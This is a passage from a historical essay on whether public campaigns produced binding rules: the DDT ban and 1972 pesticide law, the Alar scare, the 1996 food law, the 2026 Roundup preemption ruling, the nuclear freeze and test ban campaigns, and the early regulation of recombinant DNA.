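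The cancellation hearing lasted seven months, heard 125 expert witnesses and produced 9,312 pages of transcript. In September 1971, soon after the hearing began, a scientific advisory committee that the industry had requested confirmed DDT's hazards and recommended suspending it or cutting its use rapidly. In April 1972 the hearing examiner, Edmund Sweeney, instead recommended keeping nearly all the registrations. A blog post comparing the documents, *Ruckelshaus, Sweeney and DDT* (2020), reports that he found no proof of a cancer risk to people. He accepted that DDT harmed wildlife but thought its value as a pesticide outweighed the harm.

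Ruckelshaus normally delegated such cases, but he reviewed this one himself. On 14 June 1972 he cancelled almost all remaining uses of DDT, effective at the end of the year. He cited its persistence, its spread through air and water, its accumulation in living things, and the existence of substitutes. The order did not apply to exports, and it kept registrations for public health and quarantine uses. The six-month delay gave farmers time to learn to use alternatives.

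Critics still say that Ruckelshaus overruled the science for political reasons. The disagreement reached the appeals court when the manufacturers sued to overturn the ban and EDF sued to extend it. Wilkey (1973), in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc., et al., Petitioners, v. Environmental Protection Agency*, upheld the order in full. He noted that Sweeney, the examiner, was a specialist in coal mine accidents with no particular pesticide expertise, and that Ruckelshaus had read the examiner's report, heard argument and worked from the hearing record. The court only had to decide whether there was enough evidence to support the ban, and Wilkey was careful not to say that Ruckelshaus was right. He wrote that the evidence was often inconsistent and "possibly might support contrary conclusions as well".

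The two men disagreed about the cancer evidence and about how much harm to wildlife a cotton crop could justify. No experiment could settle the second question. Later research supported the concern about wildlife, confirming that a breakdown product of DDT thins the eggshells of birds of prey. Bald eagles and peregrine falcons recovered after the ban.

Ruckelshaus also took public pressure into account. *Early history of EPA* (2015) judges that the ban enhanced the activist image he wanted for EPA "without prohibitive political cost" and demonstrated the effect public pressure could have on the agency.

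### How much did the campaign change?

DDT use in the United States was falling before *Silent Spring* came out in 1962. Americans used nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 and about 13 million in 1971, according to EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972). Use fell partly because insects had grown resistant and chemists had developed better products. Public concern and government restrictions also contributed, but under the timing test from the first section, Carson can't be credited with starting the decline. The Agriculture Department had begun to cut its own spraying in 1958, and by 1967 it was spraying just over 100,000 acres a year, down from 4.9 million.

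Without the campaign, DDT use would probably have kept falling but taken longer to end. Cotton accounted for more than 80% of the remaining use, and manufacturers defended that market in court until the end of 1973. In 1975 Louisiana asked for an emergency exception to the ban so it could spray 2.25 million pounds on cotton. EPA had already allowed DDT against a forest moth in the Northwest and a weevil in Washington and Idaho, but it refused Louisiana's request.

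The campaigners also changed who could take part. *Silent Spring* created the public concern, but the lawsuits forced officials to respond to it on a timetable. Environmental Law Reporter reported one environmentalist's view that no citizens' group had before permanently stopped a damaging activity nationwide and had an appeals court uphold the result.

At home, the ban led many farmers to switch to organophosphates, which break down sooner but can poison the person applying them. Large describes a shop owner with some pesticide training who died after a bag of parathion, an organophosphate, burst in his storeroom.

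### The bargain of 1972

The lawsuits also helped produce a new statute. Nixon proposed one in February 1971. Both industry and environmentalists had reason to want it, since neither liked having judges decide cases one at a time under an old law. Ruckelshaus told senators that litigation had made the future of many important pesticides uncertain and that the bill would resolve that uncertainty.

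The Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act became law in October 1972, four months after the DDT decision. It rewrote FIFRA around a new requirement that pesticides not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". Congress defined these as risks to people or nature that were unreasonable after weighing a pesticide's benefits against its harms, including economic and social ones. A dangerous chemical could therefore stay on sale if EPA judged its benefits large enough. The Act also made it illegal to use a pesticide contrary to its label, reserved the more hazardous products for certified users, and wrote into law the right to sue over EPA's refusal to act.

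Large called the result a compromise and showed how Congress had weakened several proposals on the way.

| Subject | Earlier proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Most hazardous pesticides | Use only with written approval from an independent consultant | No such category |
| Supervision of hazardous spraying | A certified user on the site | A certified user available if needed |
| Illegal use by an individual | Citizens could sue to stop it | Only the government could enforce the rule |
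| Stocks of a cancelled pesticide | No payment to owners | Government pays owners for their loss |

Congress also barred EPA from refusing a product on the ground that farmers did not need it, so the agency could not cite an equally good existing chemical as a reason to reject a risky new one.

The payments were the most unusual concession. The House Agriculture Committee added them, arguing that the public should bear the cost of protecting itself and that firms would otherwise hesitate to invest in new products. The Senate took them out, but negotiators restored a version because powerful sectors would not accept the bill without it. Large feared that the agency would stop issuing bans if it had to pay heavily for each one. Congress eventually shared some of this concern, and in 1988 it cut back EPA's obligations to compensate holders of cancelled and suspended pesticides and to dispose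 of some stocks at public expense. Farmers and other end users can still qualify for compensation, and EPA set up a procedure for their claims after suspending the weedkiller DCPA in August 2024.

Another concession attracted less attention but became very important half a century later. States could restrict the sale and use of pesticides more tightly than EPA did, but they could not require labels "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Manufacturers who sold nationally did not want fifty different labels.

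### Did the ban cause malaria deaths?

The novelist Michael Crichton and other critics have blamed the DDT ban for tens of millions of malaria deaths in poor countries. If they were right, the ban would be among the most harmful results of any public campaign.

The American order could not have done this directly, because it applied only inside the United States and exempted exports and public health uses. Bazelon had already said that officials should give more weight to a pesticide's value against disease than to its value to a commercial crop. EDF asked the court to end the domestic public health exemption, but lost.

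The dates do not fit the claim well either. The World Health Organization gave up its goal of eradicating malaria worldwide in 1969, after resistant mosquitoes and weak health services had slowed progress. Sri Lanka is often cited as a victim of the ban, but it stopped routine spraying in 1964 because it had almost eliminated the disease. A huge epidemic followed in 1968–69. American exports of DDT fell from about 70 million pounds in 1970 to 35 million in 1972, but the order took effect only on the last day of 1972.

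Environmental concern about DDT may have cost lives in some places, though nobody has shown that it cost tens of millions. The campaign damaged DDT's reputation, and some aid donors were reluctant to pay for spraying it inside houses, which takes far less DDT than cotton farming. After South Africa replaced DDT with another class of insecticide in 1996, resistant mosquitoes returned, and annual malaria cases rose from several thousand to more than 60,000 in 2000. The government brought DDT back that year. Drug resistance also contributed to the increase. The treaty that restricted DDT worldwide in 2001 kept an exemption for disease control.

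### Alar and the apple scare

The next major pesticide alarm developed much faster. Growers sprayed Alar, a chemical made by Uniroyal, on apple trees to keep the fruit from dropping early and to make it redder and firmer. Alar breaks down into a compound called UDMH, especially when processors heat apples for juice or sauce, and UDMH caused tumours in laboratory animals. EPA proposed a ban in 1985 but withdrew the proposal after its outside scientific panel found the animal studies inadequate. EPA then ordered new studies, and on 1 February 1989 it announced that the early results were bad enough to begin cancelling Alar's use on food, a process that would take many months.

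On 26 February the CBS programme *60 Minutes* told a national audience that Alar was the most potent cancer-causing agent in the food supply. Its main source was *Intolerable Risk*, a report on pesticides in children's food by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. The NRDC had hired a publicity firm to promote the report, and the actress Meryl Streep joined the campaign. Some schools stopped serving apples and shoppers stopped buying them. Growers, including those who had not used Alar, lost many millions of dollars. Uniroyal halted American sales for food use in June, before EPA had finished its own process, and the agency then made the halt binding.

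EPA and NRDC agreed that Alar posed a cancer risk but disagreed about its size. EPA estimated that it would cause about 45 extra cancers for every million people exposed over a lifetime. NRDC estimated about 240 for every million children from what they ate before the age of six. Much of the gap came from their different values for the potency of UDMH. NRDC used a value roughly ten times EPA's, from an older study of the kind the scientific panel had rejected. NRDC had better grounds for using a newer food survey, which found that small children ate more apples than EPA had assumed. When the new animal studies were complete, EPA lowered its estimate further but still classed UDMH as a probable human carcinogen.

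Both estimates were small beside the overall risk of cancer, which is more than 250,000 in a million, but far above one in a million, the level EPA generally treated as negligible. A parent could reasonably want Alar gone without believing that an apple was dangerous, but the television report obscured that distinction. Washington State growers sued CBS and lost because they could not prove that the broadcast was false.

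### Can alarm feed on itself?

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used Alar as one of their main examples in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). They began with the psychological finding that people judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of an example, so a vivid story makes a risk seem larger. Most people know little about the risk, so they take the worry of others as evidence and become worried too. Some doubters keep quiet to avoid looking callous or bought by industry, and their silence makes the agreement look stronger than it is. Each round of concern creates more news coverage, which supplies more examples.

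Kuran and Sunstein called this an "availability cascade." They called activists, firms and others who set out to start one "availability entrepreneurs." They warned that politicians then adopt rules that direct heavy spending to small risks and neglect larger ones. Their remedies included more scientific review inside agencies, a congressional committee to compare risks, and better public information.

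Defenders of the Alar campaign reply that the alarm pushed policy in a direction EPA had already chosen. The agency had tried to act four years earlier and had just announced that it would try again. On this view, the scare sped up the withdrawal, which protected consumers sooner, and affected who paid for it. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, the psychologist Paul Slovic and others have also criticized Sunstein's wider work on fear. They argue that apparent mistakes about probability often reflect people's values, such as a stronger objection to risks that others impose on them or on children.

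Kuran and Sunstein accepted that cascades can be useful and that indifference can spread in the same way. The history of DDT supports that concession, because officials allowed most uses for years while their own advisers recommended a phase-out. Comparing DDT with Alar also suggests that Kuran and Sunstein's warning applies most when alarm takes effect without a formal review of the evidence. DDT was banned nationally only after a seven-month hearing, and Ruckelshaus had to give written reasons, which an appeals court later reviewed. With Alar, shoppers reacted directly to television coverage, so nobody had to weigh the evidence first, and growers who had never used the chemical had no chance to say so.

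### A court ruling and the law of 1996

The Alar scare drew attention to how much pesticide children eat. In 1993 a National Research Council committee, which Congress had requested before the scare, reported that federal limits did not account enough for children's diets and development. But concern about children did not produce a law by itself, and the Congress elected in 1994 was generally hostile to new regulation.

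A lawsuit changed what industry wanted. Since 1958 the Delaney Clause, a provision of food law, had prohibited additives that caused cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. It also covered pesticide residues that became concentrated in processed food. In 1988 EPA decided to ignore risks it considered negligible. NRDC and others sued, and in *Les v. Reilly* (1992) a federal appeals court held that the clause allowed no such exception. EPA now had to consider withdrawing approval from dozens of widely used pesticides, including some whose risks it thought trivial.

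Chemical firms, food processors and growers needed Congress to change the law, so environmental groups could demand something in return. The House passed the Food Quality Protection Act 417 to 0 in July 1996, and President Clinton signed it in August. The act removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause, which was industry's main goal, and limited states' power to set stricter residue limits. In exchange, every residue in food had to meet a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm", and EPA had to review all existing limits within ten years.

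The Act also required an extra tenfold margin of safety for infants and children. Regulators usually take the highest dose that does not harm animals and divide it by 100, which allows a factor of ten for differences between animals and people and another ten for differences among people. If that dose is 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day, the usual limit is 0.01 milligrams per kilogram, and the extra margin lowers it to 0.001. EPA may choose a different margin if reliable data show that it would be safe for children, and it has often done so, which has frustrated environmental groups.

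Congress would probably not have passed such a law in 1996 without the ruling. The most important pressure came from a lawsuit that made the existing law intolerable to industry, much as the DDT cases had made manufacturers more willing to accept a new statute in 1972. Public alarm over Alar probably influenced the law's provisions on children more than whether it passed.

### Roundup and the limits of state lawsuits

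Lawsuits have also been the main source of pressure on glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. EPA disagreed and approved labels with no cancer warning. Tens of thousands of people with cancer sued anyway, many under state laws that require manufacturers to warn of dangers.

John Durnell had used Roundup for two decades before doctors diagnosed him with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) reports that a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had failed to warn him, and that a state appeals court upheld the verdict. Monsanto argued that the 1972 clause on labels preempted his claim, an argument most lower courts had rejected.

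On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, by seven votes to two, that the federal pesticide law, FIFRA, preempts state failure-to-warn claims over Roundup and cancer. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan crossed the usual ideological lines to join Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion (Hjelmaas 2026, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). EPA had approved the label without a cancer warning, so a verdict punishing Monsanto for omitting one would impose a requirement "in addition to or different from" the federal one.

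FIFRA also provides that registration is no defence if a product's label is misleading. The majority read this as applying to EPA enforcement, not to state lawsuits, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SCOTUS Holds FIFRA Expressly Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims*. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, answered that Durnell's claim paralleled federal law and so added nothing to it.

The ruling has limits. *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the barred claims as those that depend on a health warning EPA had assessed and found unnecessary. Monsanto's proposed $7.25 billion settlement of Roundup claims was also still before a Missouri judge. But experts quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026) had said that a win for the company could greatly reduce its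 liability in the remaining cases.

Congress had been debating similar protection for the company in a farm bill. Preemption has also kept states from setting their own rules on reactor safety, but here it applied to jury verdicts as well as statutes. People who want a cancer warning on Roundup now have to persuade EPA or Congress to require one.

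## Did the nuclear freeze movement change anything binding?

Opponents of the nuclear arms race had no equivalent of the pesticide law, which opponents of DDT could ask a court to make an agency apply. A treaty limiting both superpowers needed a willing president, two-thirds of the Senate and Soviet agreement. The movement's best hope at home was that Congress would refuse to pay for new weapons.

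Randall Forsberg, a doctoral student in arms control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the freeze in April 1980 in her four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to adopt a "mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons". The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* later quoted this text to attack it. The freeze would also cover missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry nuclear weapons, and each country would need to be able to check the other's compliance. Both would keep their existing weapons, and reductions would come later.

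A ban on deployment alone would have let both countries stockpile new missiles, and a ban on testing alone would have let them keep building proven designs. Forsberg's proposal closed both loopholes, which made it simple to explain but very ambitious as a treaty.

### Why the idea spread

President Johnson had already suggested a freeze in the 1960s, and Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, proposed one for strategic weapons in 1979. Several peace groups wanted the United States to stop building weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. In December 1979 Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop. She explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people". Opponents could not easily dismiss a bilateral freeze as one-sided disarmament, and people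 could form an opinion on it without understanding missile accuracy.

The *Call* attracted little notice at first. Its promoters planned to win over peace groups, then large national organisations, then the wider public, before entering electoral politics by 1984. Activists in western Massachusetts moved faster and put the freeze on local ballots in November 1980, winning in 59 of 62 towns. According to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, a study based on White House files, Ronald Reagan carried 33 of these towns in the presidential election the same day, and 30 of the 33 backed the freeze. Campaigners elsewhere copied the ballot campaign.

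The Reagan administration's talk of nuclear war then drove much of the freeze movement's growth. Secretary of State Alexander Haig told members of Congress that the United States might fire a nuclear weapon "for demonstrative purposes" in a European war. Officials urged people to build bomb shelters and cities to plan mass evacuations. *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright, 2022) reports that 70% of Americans in a September 1981 Gallup poll thought nuclear war was a real possibility.

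The sociologist David Meyer says that movements against nuclear weapons tend to grow when experts disagree. In *How to Save the World*, he argues that specialists usually prefer to settle policy among themselves and appeal to the public only when they are losing. Roger Molander, who had worked on nuclear weapons for the National Security Council under three presidents, fits this description. In April 1982 he organised a week of talks, films and vigils in 650 communities.

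### Marches, ballots and polls

The New York demonstration of 12 June 1982 was huge even by the lowest estimates. Time's *Throngs protest nuclear arms* reported 150,000 marchers and another 350,000 people who joined them in Central Park.

In autumn 1982, about a third of the American electorate could vote on the freeze. Wisconsin approved it in September. On 2 November, voters backed it in eight more states, the District of Columbia and 29 cities and counties, by an average of 60% to 40% (Jagoda, 1982, *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states*). Arizona was the only state to reject it. It won 66% of the vote in New Jersey but only 52.3% in California, where Reagan had campaigned against it.

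None of these votes could limit nuclear weapons. California's measure required the governor to write to the president and other officials, and New Jersey's was advisory. Campaigners had chosen a venue where they could win, but it had no authority over weapons policy.

Five national polls in 1983 found average support of 72% for a nuclear freeze, with 20% opposed. These figures measured people's preferences more than how much the issue mattered to them. In March 1982, a Newsweek poll found 60% in favour of a freeze, although 43% of respondents had not heard of the campaign.

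### What Congress passed

Senators Edward Kennedy and Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution on 10 March 1982, years before the campaign had planned to seek one. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected the freeze and endorsed Reagan's proposal for reductions instead, as the Christian Science Monitor's *Senate committee kills nuclear-freeze proposal* (1982) reported the day before the New York march.

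The House came much closer to endorsing the freeze. On 5 August it voted 204 to 202 to replace it with a substitute from William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, according to Voteview. The substitute favoured a freeze only after both countries had cut their forces sharply to equal levels (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

Democrats gained seats in the November elections and tried again. The debate took 42 hours over six days, much of it on whether the resolution would bind the president. Robert Michel, the Republican leader, compared it to "trying to embrace 50 pounds of jello" (Mackay, *The nuclear freeze resolution*, 1983). The House passed the resolution on 4 May 1983 by 278 votes to 149.

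Amendments removed most of the freeze resolution's force. According to Voteview's summary, nothing in the resolution would prevent the "modernization and deployment" of American weapons until the United States and the Soviet Union ratified an agreement. Even under a freeze, the United States could replace old weapons one for one with weapons of the same type. Another amendment would have cancelled the freeze if negotiated reductions did not follow within a reasonable period. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* described the measure as non-binding and predicted that Reagan would veto it if the Senate passed it.

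Twenty days later the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads (Voteview). Since the House has 435 members, at least 82 must have supported both the freeze and the missile. The resolution's wording let members vote for both without contradiction, so they could satisfy campaigners without stopping a weapon. On 31 October the Senate set aside Kennedy's freeze amendment by 58 votes to 40 (Voteview).

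### Missiles and test explosions

The movement has a better claim to a binding result on the MX missile, because Congress withheld money for it. In December 1982 the House voted 245 to 176 to delete all $988 million for the missile, according to Voteview. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the freeze with the first successful rebellion against a major American weapons programme, though they noted that Congress as a whole had only held up the money.

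Members gave different reasons for that vote. Representative Geraldine Ferraro, who had twice voted for the MX, said she switched because she supported the freeze. But the Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public* said members finally turned against the MX because of "dense pack", a plan to place the missiles close together in Wyoming. Critics compared this arrangement to the American planes lined up at Pearl Harbor.

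A presidential commission then recommended putting the missiles in existing silos instead, and Congress restored the money in May 1983. But by July the House majority for the missile had shrunk to 13 votes. In 1984 the House agreed to only 15 of the 40 missiles Reagan wanted for the next year, and only if the Soviet Union stayed away from arms talks. By 1985 some of the missile's supporters wanted to stop buying it. The Christian Science Monitor reported that four Democratic senators gave the budget deficit as a main reason.

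The United States deployed 50 MX missiles, down from a planned 200. Cortright attributes the reduction to a five-year lobbying campaign that ran alongside the freeze. He is a careful historian, but he also directed SANE, one of the groups involved. Reagan had already reduced the plan to 100 missiles in October 1981, before the freeze reached Congress. Later pressure can therefore explain at most the cut from 100 to 50, to which the deficit and a poor basing plan also contributed.

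The movement's other binding success in Congress took longer. After the 1984 election, campaigners tried to achieve part of the freeze through spending bills, focusing on money for nuclear tests. In October 1992, President George H. W. Bush signed a law suspending American tests for nine months and restricting them afterwards. Lobbying had kept the proposal before Congress, but Congress acted only after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the main argument for testing had weakened. Without the campaign, some limit on testing would probably still have come in the 1990s, though perhaps not in 1992.

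### Did the movement change Reagan's mind?

Most claims for the freeze movement's influence are about its effect on President Reagan. He came to office opposed to every arms control agreement his predecessors had negotiated, but in December 1987 he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

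| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1981 | Reagan commits himself to arms talks after a visit from the West German chancellor |
| Autumn 1981 | Huge protests in Europe; Reagan proposes the "zero option", with no intermediate-range missiles on either side |
| March–May 1982 | Freeze resolution in Congress; Reagan says nuclear war "cannot be won" and proposes cuts in strategic weapons |
| March 1983 | Reagan announces the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles |
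| November 1983 | War scare over a NATO exercise; new American missiles reach Europe; Soviet negotiators leave the talks |
| January 1984 | Reagan calls for better relations with Moscow |
| March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev takes power |
| February 1987 | Gorbachev agrees to a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty |

The historian Lawrence Wittner, writing for the Arms Control Association, and the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf both credit protest with pushing Reagan towards negotiation. The best evidence for their view comes from private papers. In April 1982 William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". Another aide warned that month that it could capture public debate "at the expense of virtually everything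 other than jobs". David Gergen, the White House communications director, later recalled that colleagues saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program".

The White House also worried about losing votes. Catholic voters had helped elect Reagan, and in 1982 the American bishops were drafting a letter condemning the arms race. Maar found an anonymous memo from that December that proposed using abortion to divide the bishops and protect the Catholic vote in 1984.

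These papers leave little doubt that officials took the movement seriously, but most of them concern how to beat it. One aide argued that the administration should adopt "freeze language" to "win the propaganda battle". Gergen and Robert McFarlane ran a group that sent officials around the country to speak against the freeze. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the campaign, though the FBI had found no evidence of Soviet control. The papers are strong evidence that the movement changed what Reagan said in 1982, but much weaker evidence that it changed what his negotiators offered.

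The timing also suggests that European protesters influenced the early talks more than American ones did. When Reagan proposed the zero option in November 1981, few Americans had heard of the freeze. But about 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn that autumn, 250,000 in London and 400,000 in Amsterdam, according to Air University Press' *Dreams for a Decade*. In a passage quoted by the History News Network, Reagan recalled that Haig had wanted early negotiations partly because support for unilateral disarmament was growing in Europe. NATO governments had also promised in 1979 to pursue talks while preparing to deploy new missiles, so some negotiation was likely even without the protests.

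### Reagan, the war scare and Gorbachev

A competing explanation is Reagan's own beliefs. He hated nuclear weapons, although many of his advisers thought abolishing them was foolish. The historian Stephanie Freeman accepts this but argues that it made activists more influential, because the president shared their ultimate goal. In *A Conversation with Dr. Stephanie Freeman* (Johnson, 2024), she says that Reagan met the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott in December 1982 and later mentioned Caldicott in National Security Council meetings on arms control. He mentioned activists mainly because he wanted to prove that building up weapons first would work better than their strategy.

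In *Dreams for a Decade*, a review of Freeman's book, Griffith (2025) objects that Freeman exaggerates the movement's effect on policy. Reagan never accepted a halt to production or deployment. He kept to the zero option and sent hundreds of missiles to Western Europe. American negotiators later traded these missiles for the Soviet ones. Reagan had argued in 1983 that a freeze "would remove any incentive for the Soviets to negotiate seriously". An immediate freeze would indeed have left the Soviet missiles in place and NATO without new ones to trade. The INF Treaty went further than the freeze for this class of weapon, but Reagan reached it through a strategy the campaigners had opposed.

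Griffith's objection is convincing on the terms of the treaty, which closely followed Reagan's 1981 offer, but less so on timing. In the autumn of 1983 Reagan privately told George Shultz, Haig's successor, that if "arms control remains an issue" he might propose to the Soviet leader that they abolish nuclear weapons. He linked the idea to political pressure as well as to his own hopes.

Other historians emphasise the war scare of November 1983, when the NATO exercise Able Archer alarmed Soviet intelligence. The political scientist Beth Fischer argues that Reagan's policy changed soon afterwards, in January 1984, because he had recognised how easily a war could start by accident. The scare helps to explain his more conciliatory speeches that winter, but not the change in his language in April 1982. The causes also overlap. Reagan wrote that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear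 attack on Kansas, had left him "greatly depressed". Nearly 100 million people watched it, at a time when the movement had made nuclear war a national subject.

The change in Reagan's tone also helped him politically. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan carried 49 states against Walter Mondale. Voters who supported a freeze could now vote for a president who promised negotiations. Maar argues that the Strategic Defense Initiative helped Reagan take over the freeze campaign's momentum, since he too could promise an escape from nuclear war. Press coverage of the freeze had already fallen sharply.

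Meyer thinks such movements usually end this way, with protest declining once governments appear able to manage the problem, even if they have not solved it. Yet he also credits the freeze with restoring arms control. He warns that officials' memoirs tend to understate a movement's influence because officials seldom admit to giving way. This warning applies less to the White House memos of 1982, whose writers did not expect campaigners to read them.

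No agreement followed until the Soviet side changed its position too. Gorbachev had previously tied any deal on intermediate-range missiles to limits on Reagan's missile defences. In February 1987 he spent time with activists at a three-day forum in Moscow, and later that month he dropped the condition. Freeman reports that Gorbachev later said these conversations had influenced him. But he also needed to reduce military spending, and praising Western peace activists helped Soviet diplomacy, so his statement is only moderate evidence that the activists influenced him.

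Without the American movement, Reagan would probably have used his harsher language for longer and faced less resistance in Congress over the MX missile. He and Gorbachev could still have agreed on the INF Treaty, because by 1987 both wanted one and its central idea dated from before the freeze became a national issue.

### Why the test ban campaign got a treaty

An earlier campaign against nuclear weapons had won a binding rule. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Fallout from later tests reached people much further away and contained strontium-90, which behaves in the body much like calcium. Cows ate contaminated grass, children drank the milk, and the strontium settled in their bones and teeth. From 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected baby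 teeth to measure it, and their first results, in 1961, showed levels had risen during the years of heavy testing.

SANE, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, grew out of a 1957 meeting in Manhattan and campaigned to end nuclear testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union voluntarily paused testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. That November, tens of thousands of women left their homes and jobs for a day to protest, in a campaign called Women Strike for Peace.

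The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war and gave President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a strong reason to seek an agreement. Norman Cousins, a founder of SANE, carried messages between them. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The US Senate approved it 80 to 19.

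The Cuban missile crisis helps explain why agreement came in 1963, but negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958, in large part because of concern about fallout. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later said the campaigners had done more than the government's arms control officials to move Kennedy towards the treaty. His recollection carries some weight because he was one of those officials. Without the protests, Kennedy and Khrushchev might still have looked for an agreement after the crisis, but a ban on atmospheric tests would have been a less obvious choice.

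The test ban was also much easier to check than a freeze on production, which would have required inspections inside weapons factories. Other countries could detect an atmospheric explosion from outside the Soviet Union, but a small underground test could resemble an earthquake. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet government would accept only three, according to a book extract from Macmillan. The negotiators therefore left underground tests out of the ban.

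Leaving out underground tests also made the treaty acceptable to the military, because both countries could keep developing weapons. Meyer notes that the number of tests rose after 1963. A freeze would have stopped the MX and every other new nuclear weapon that Reagan wanted. Kennedy had asked Cousins to help build public support for ratification, whereas Reagan's staff organised against the freeze. The campaigners of the 1960s were also protesting against fallout that was already in their children's milk. Once the treaty had largely removed that danger, many of them stopped campaigning, although the arms race continued.

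The ban on atmospheric tests is still in force. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. It expired in February 2026 with no successor, leaving both countries without a binding limit on the size of their strategic arsenals.

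## Why did recombinant DNA get guidelines and a city ordinance but no federal law?

The first warnings about recombinant DNA came from the biologists doing the research, whereas car makers and pesticide firms resisted the people who called their products dangerous. The biologists asked for limits on their own work in 1973, before any public campaign and before the technique had harmed anyone.

To move a gene from one organism into another, a scientist starts with a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries apart from its chromosome. The scientist cuts the plasmid with an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends. The same enzyme leaves matching ends on DNA from a frog or a virus, so the two pieces can join. The scientist then puts the combined ring into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene whenever it divides.

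Most laboratories used *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Scientists feared that a laboratory strain carrying, say, a tumour virus gene might infect a worker and pass the gene to other bacteria, which could spread it through the population. They had no evidence that this would happen and, at first, no good way to rule it out.

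### The scientists' pause

In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York State, telephoned to urge him not to put such genes into a bacterium that grows in people. Berg postponed that part of the experiment, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson became director of the funding agency NIH in 1975 and had to manage the controversy that followed.

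In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference in New Hampshire that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. The participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973), who chaired the conference, wrote to the Academy that some of the new molecules were "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public".

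The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 its members published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or similar carriers. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Boyer and Cohen both signed, although their own work had helped prompt the concern.

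In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. Berg chose whom to invite, and nearly all were molecular biologists. Sixteen reporters could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent an open letter calling for public participation and arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Few experts on infectious disease attended. When a British specialist asked which members of one panel had handled organisms that cause epidemics, the panel admitted they had too little experience.

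The participants disagreed sharply. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without the restrictions the panel proposed. On the third evening a group of lawyers explained how courts and regulators might treat an accident, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over the rules. Fredrickson writes that this strengthened the scientists' resolve to settle the matter themselves. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and only four or five people voted against it the next day.

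The scientists agreed to resume most experiments, with precautions that matched the estimated risk, and to postpone a few, such as copying toxin genes. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* deals almost entirely with containment. It mentions large-scale industrial use only briefly and leaves out biological weapons and the public's part in deciding what research to do. Critics of the research had raised both of these omitted subjects, according to Peterson's *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010). Senator Edward Kennedy, quoted in *Germ Line Gene Editing*, complained that the scientists were making public policy and "making it in private".

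### Guidelines backed by grant money

The next day, an NIH advisory committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. On 23 June 1976, NIH replaced the statement with detailed guidelines, which it described as stricter (NIH, 1976).

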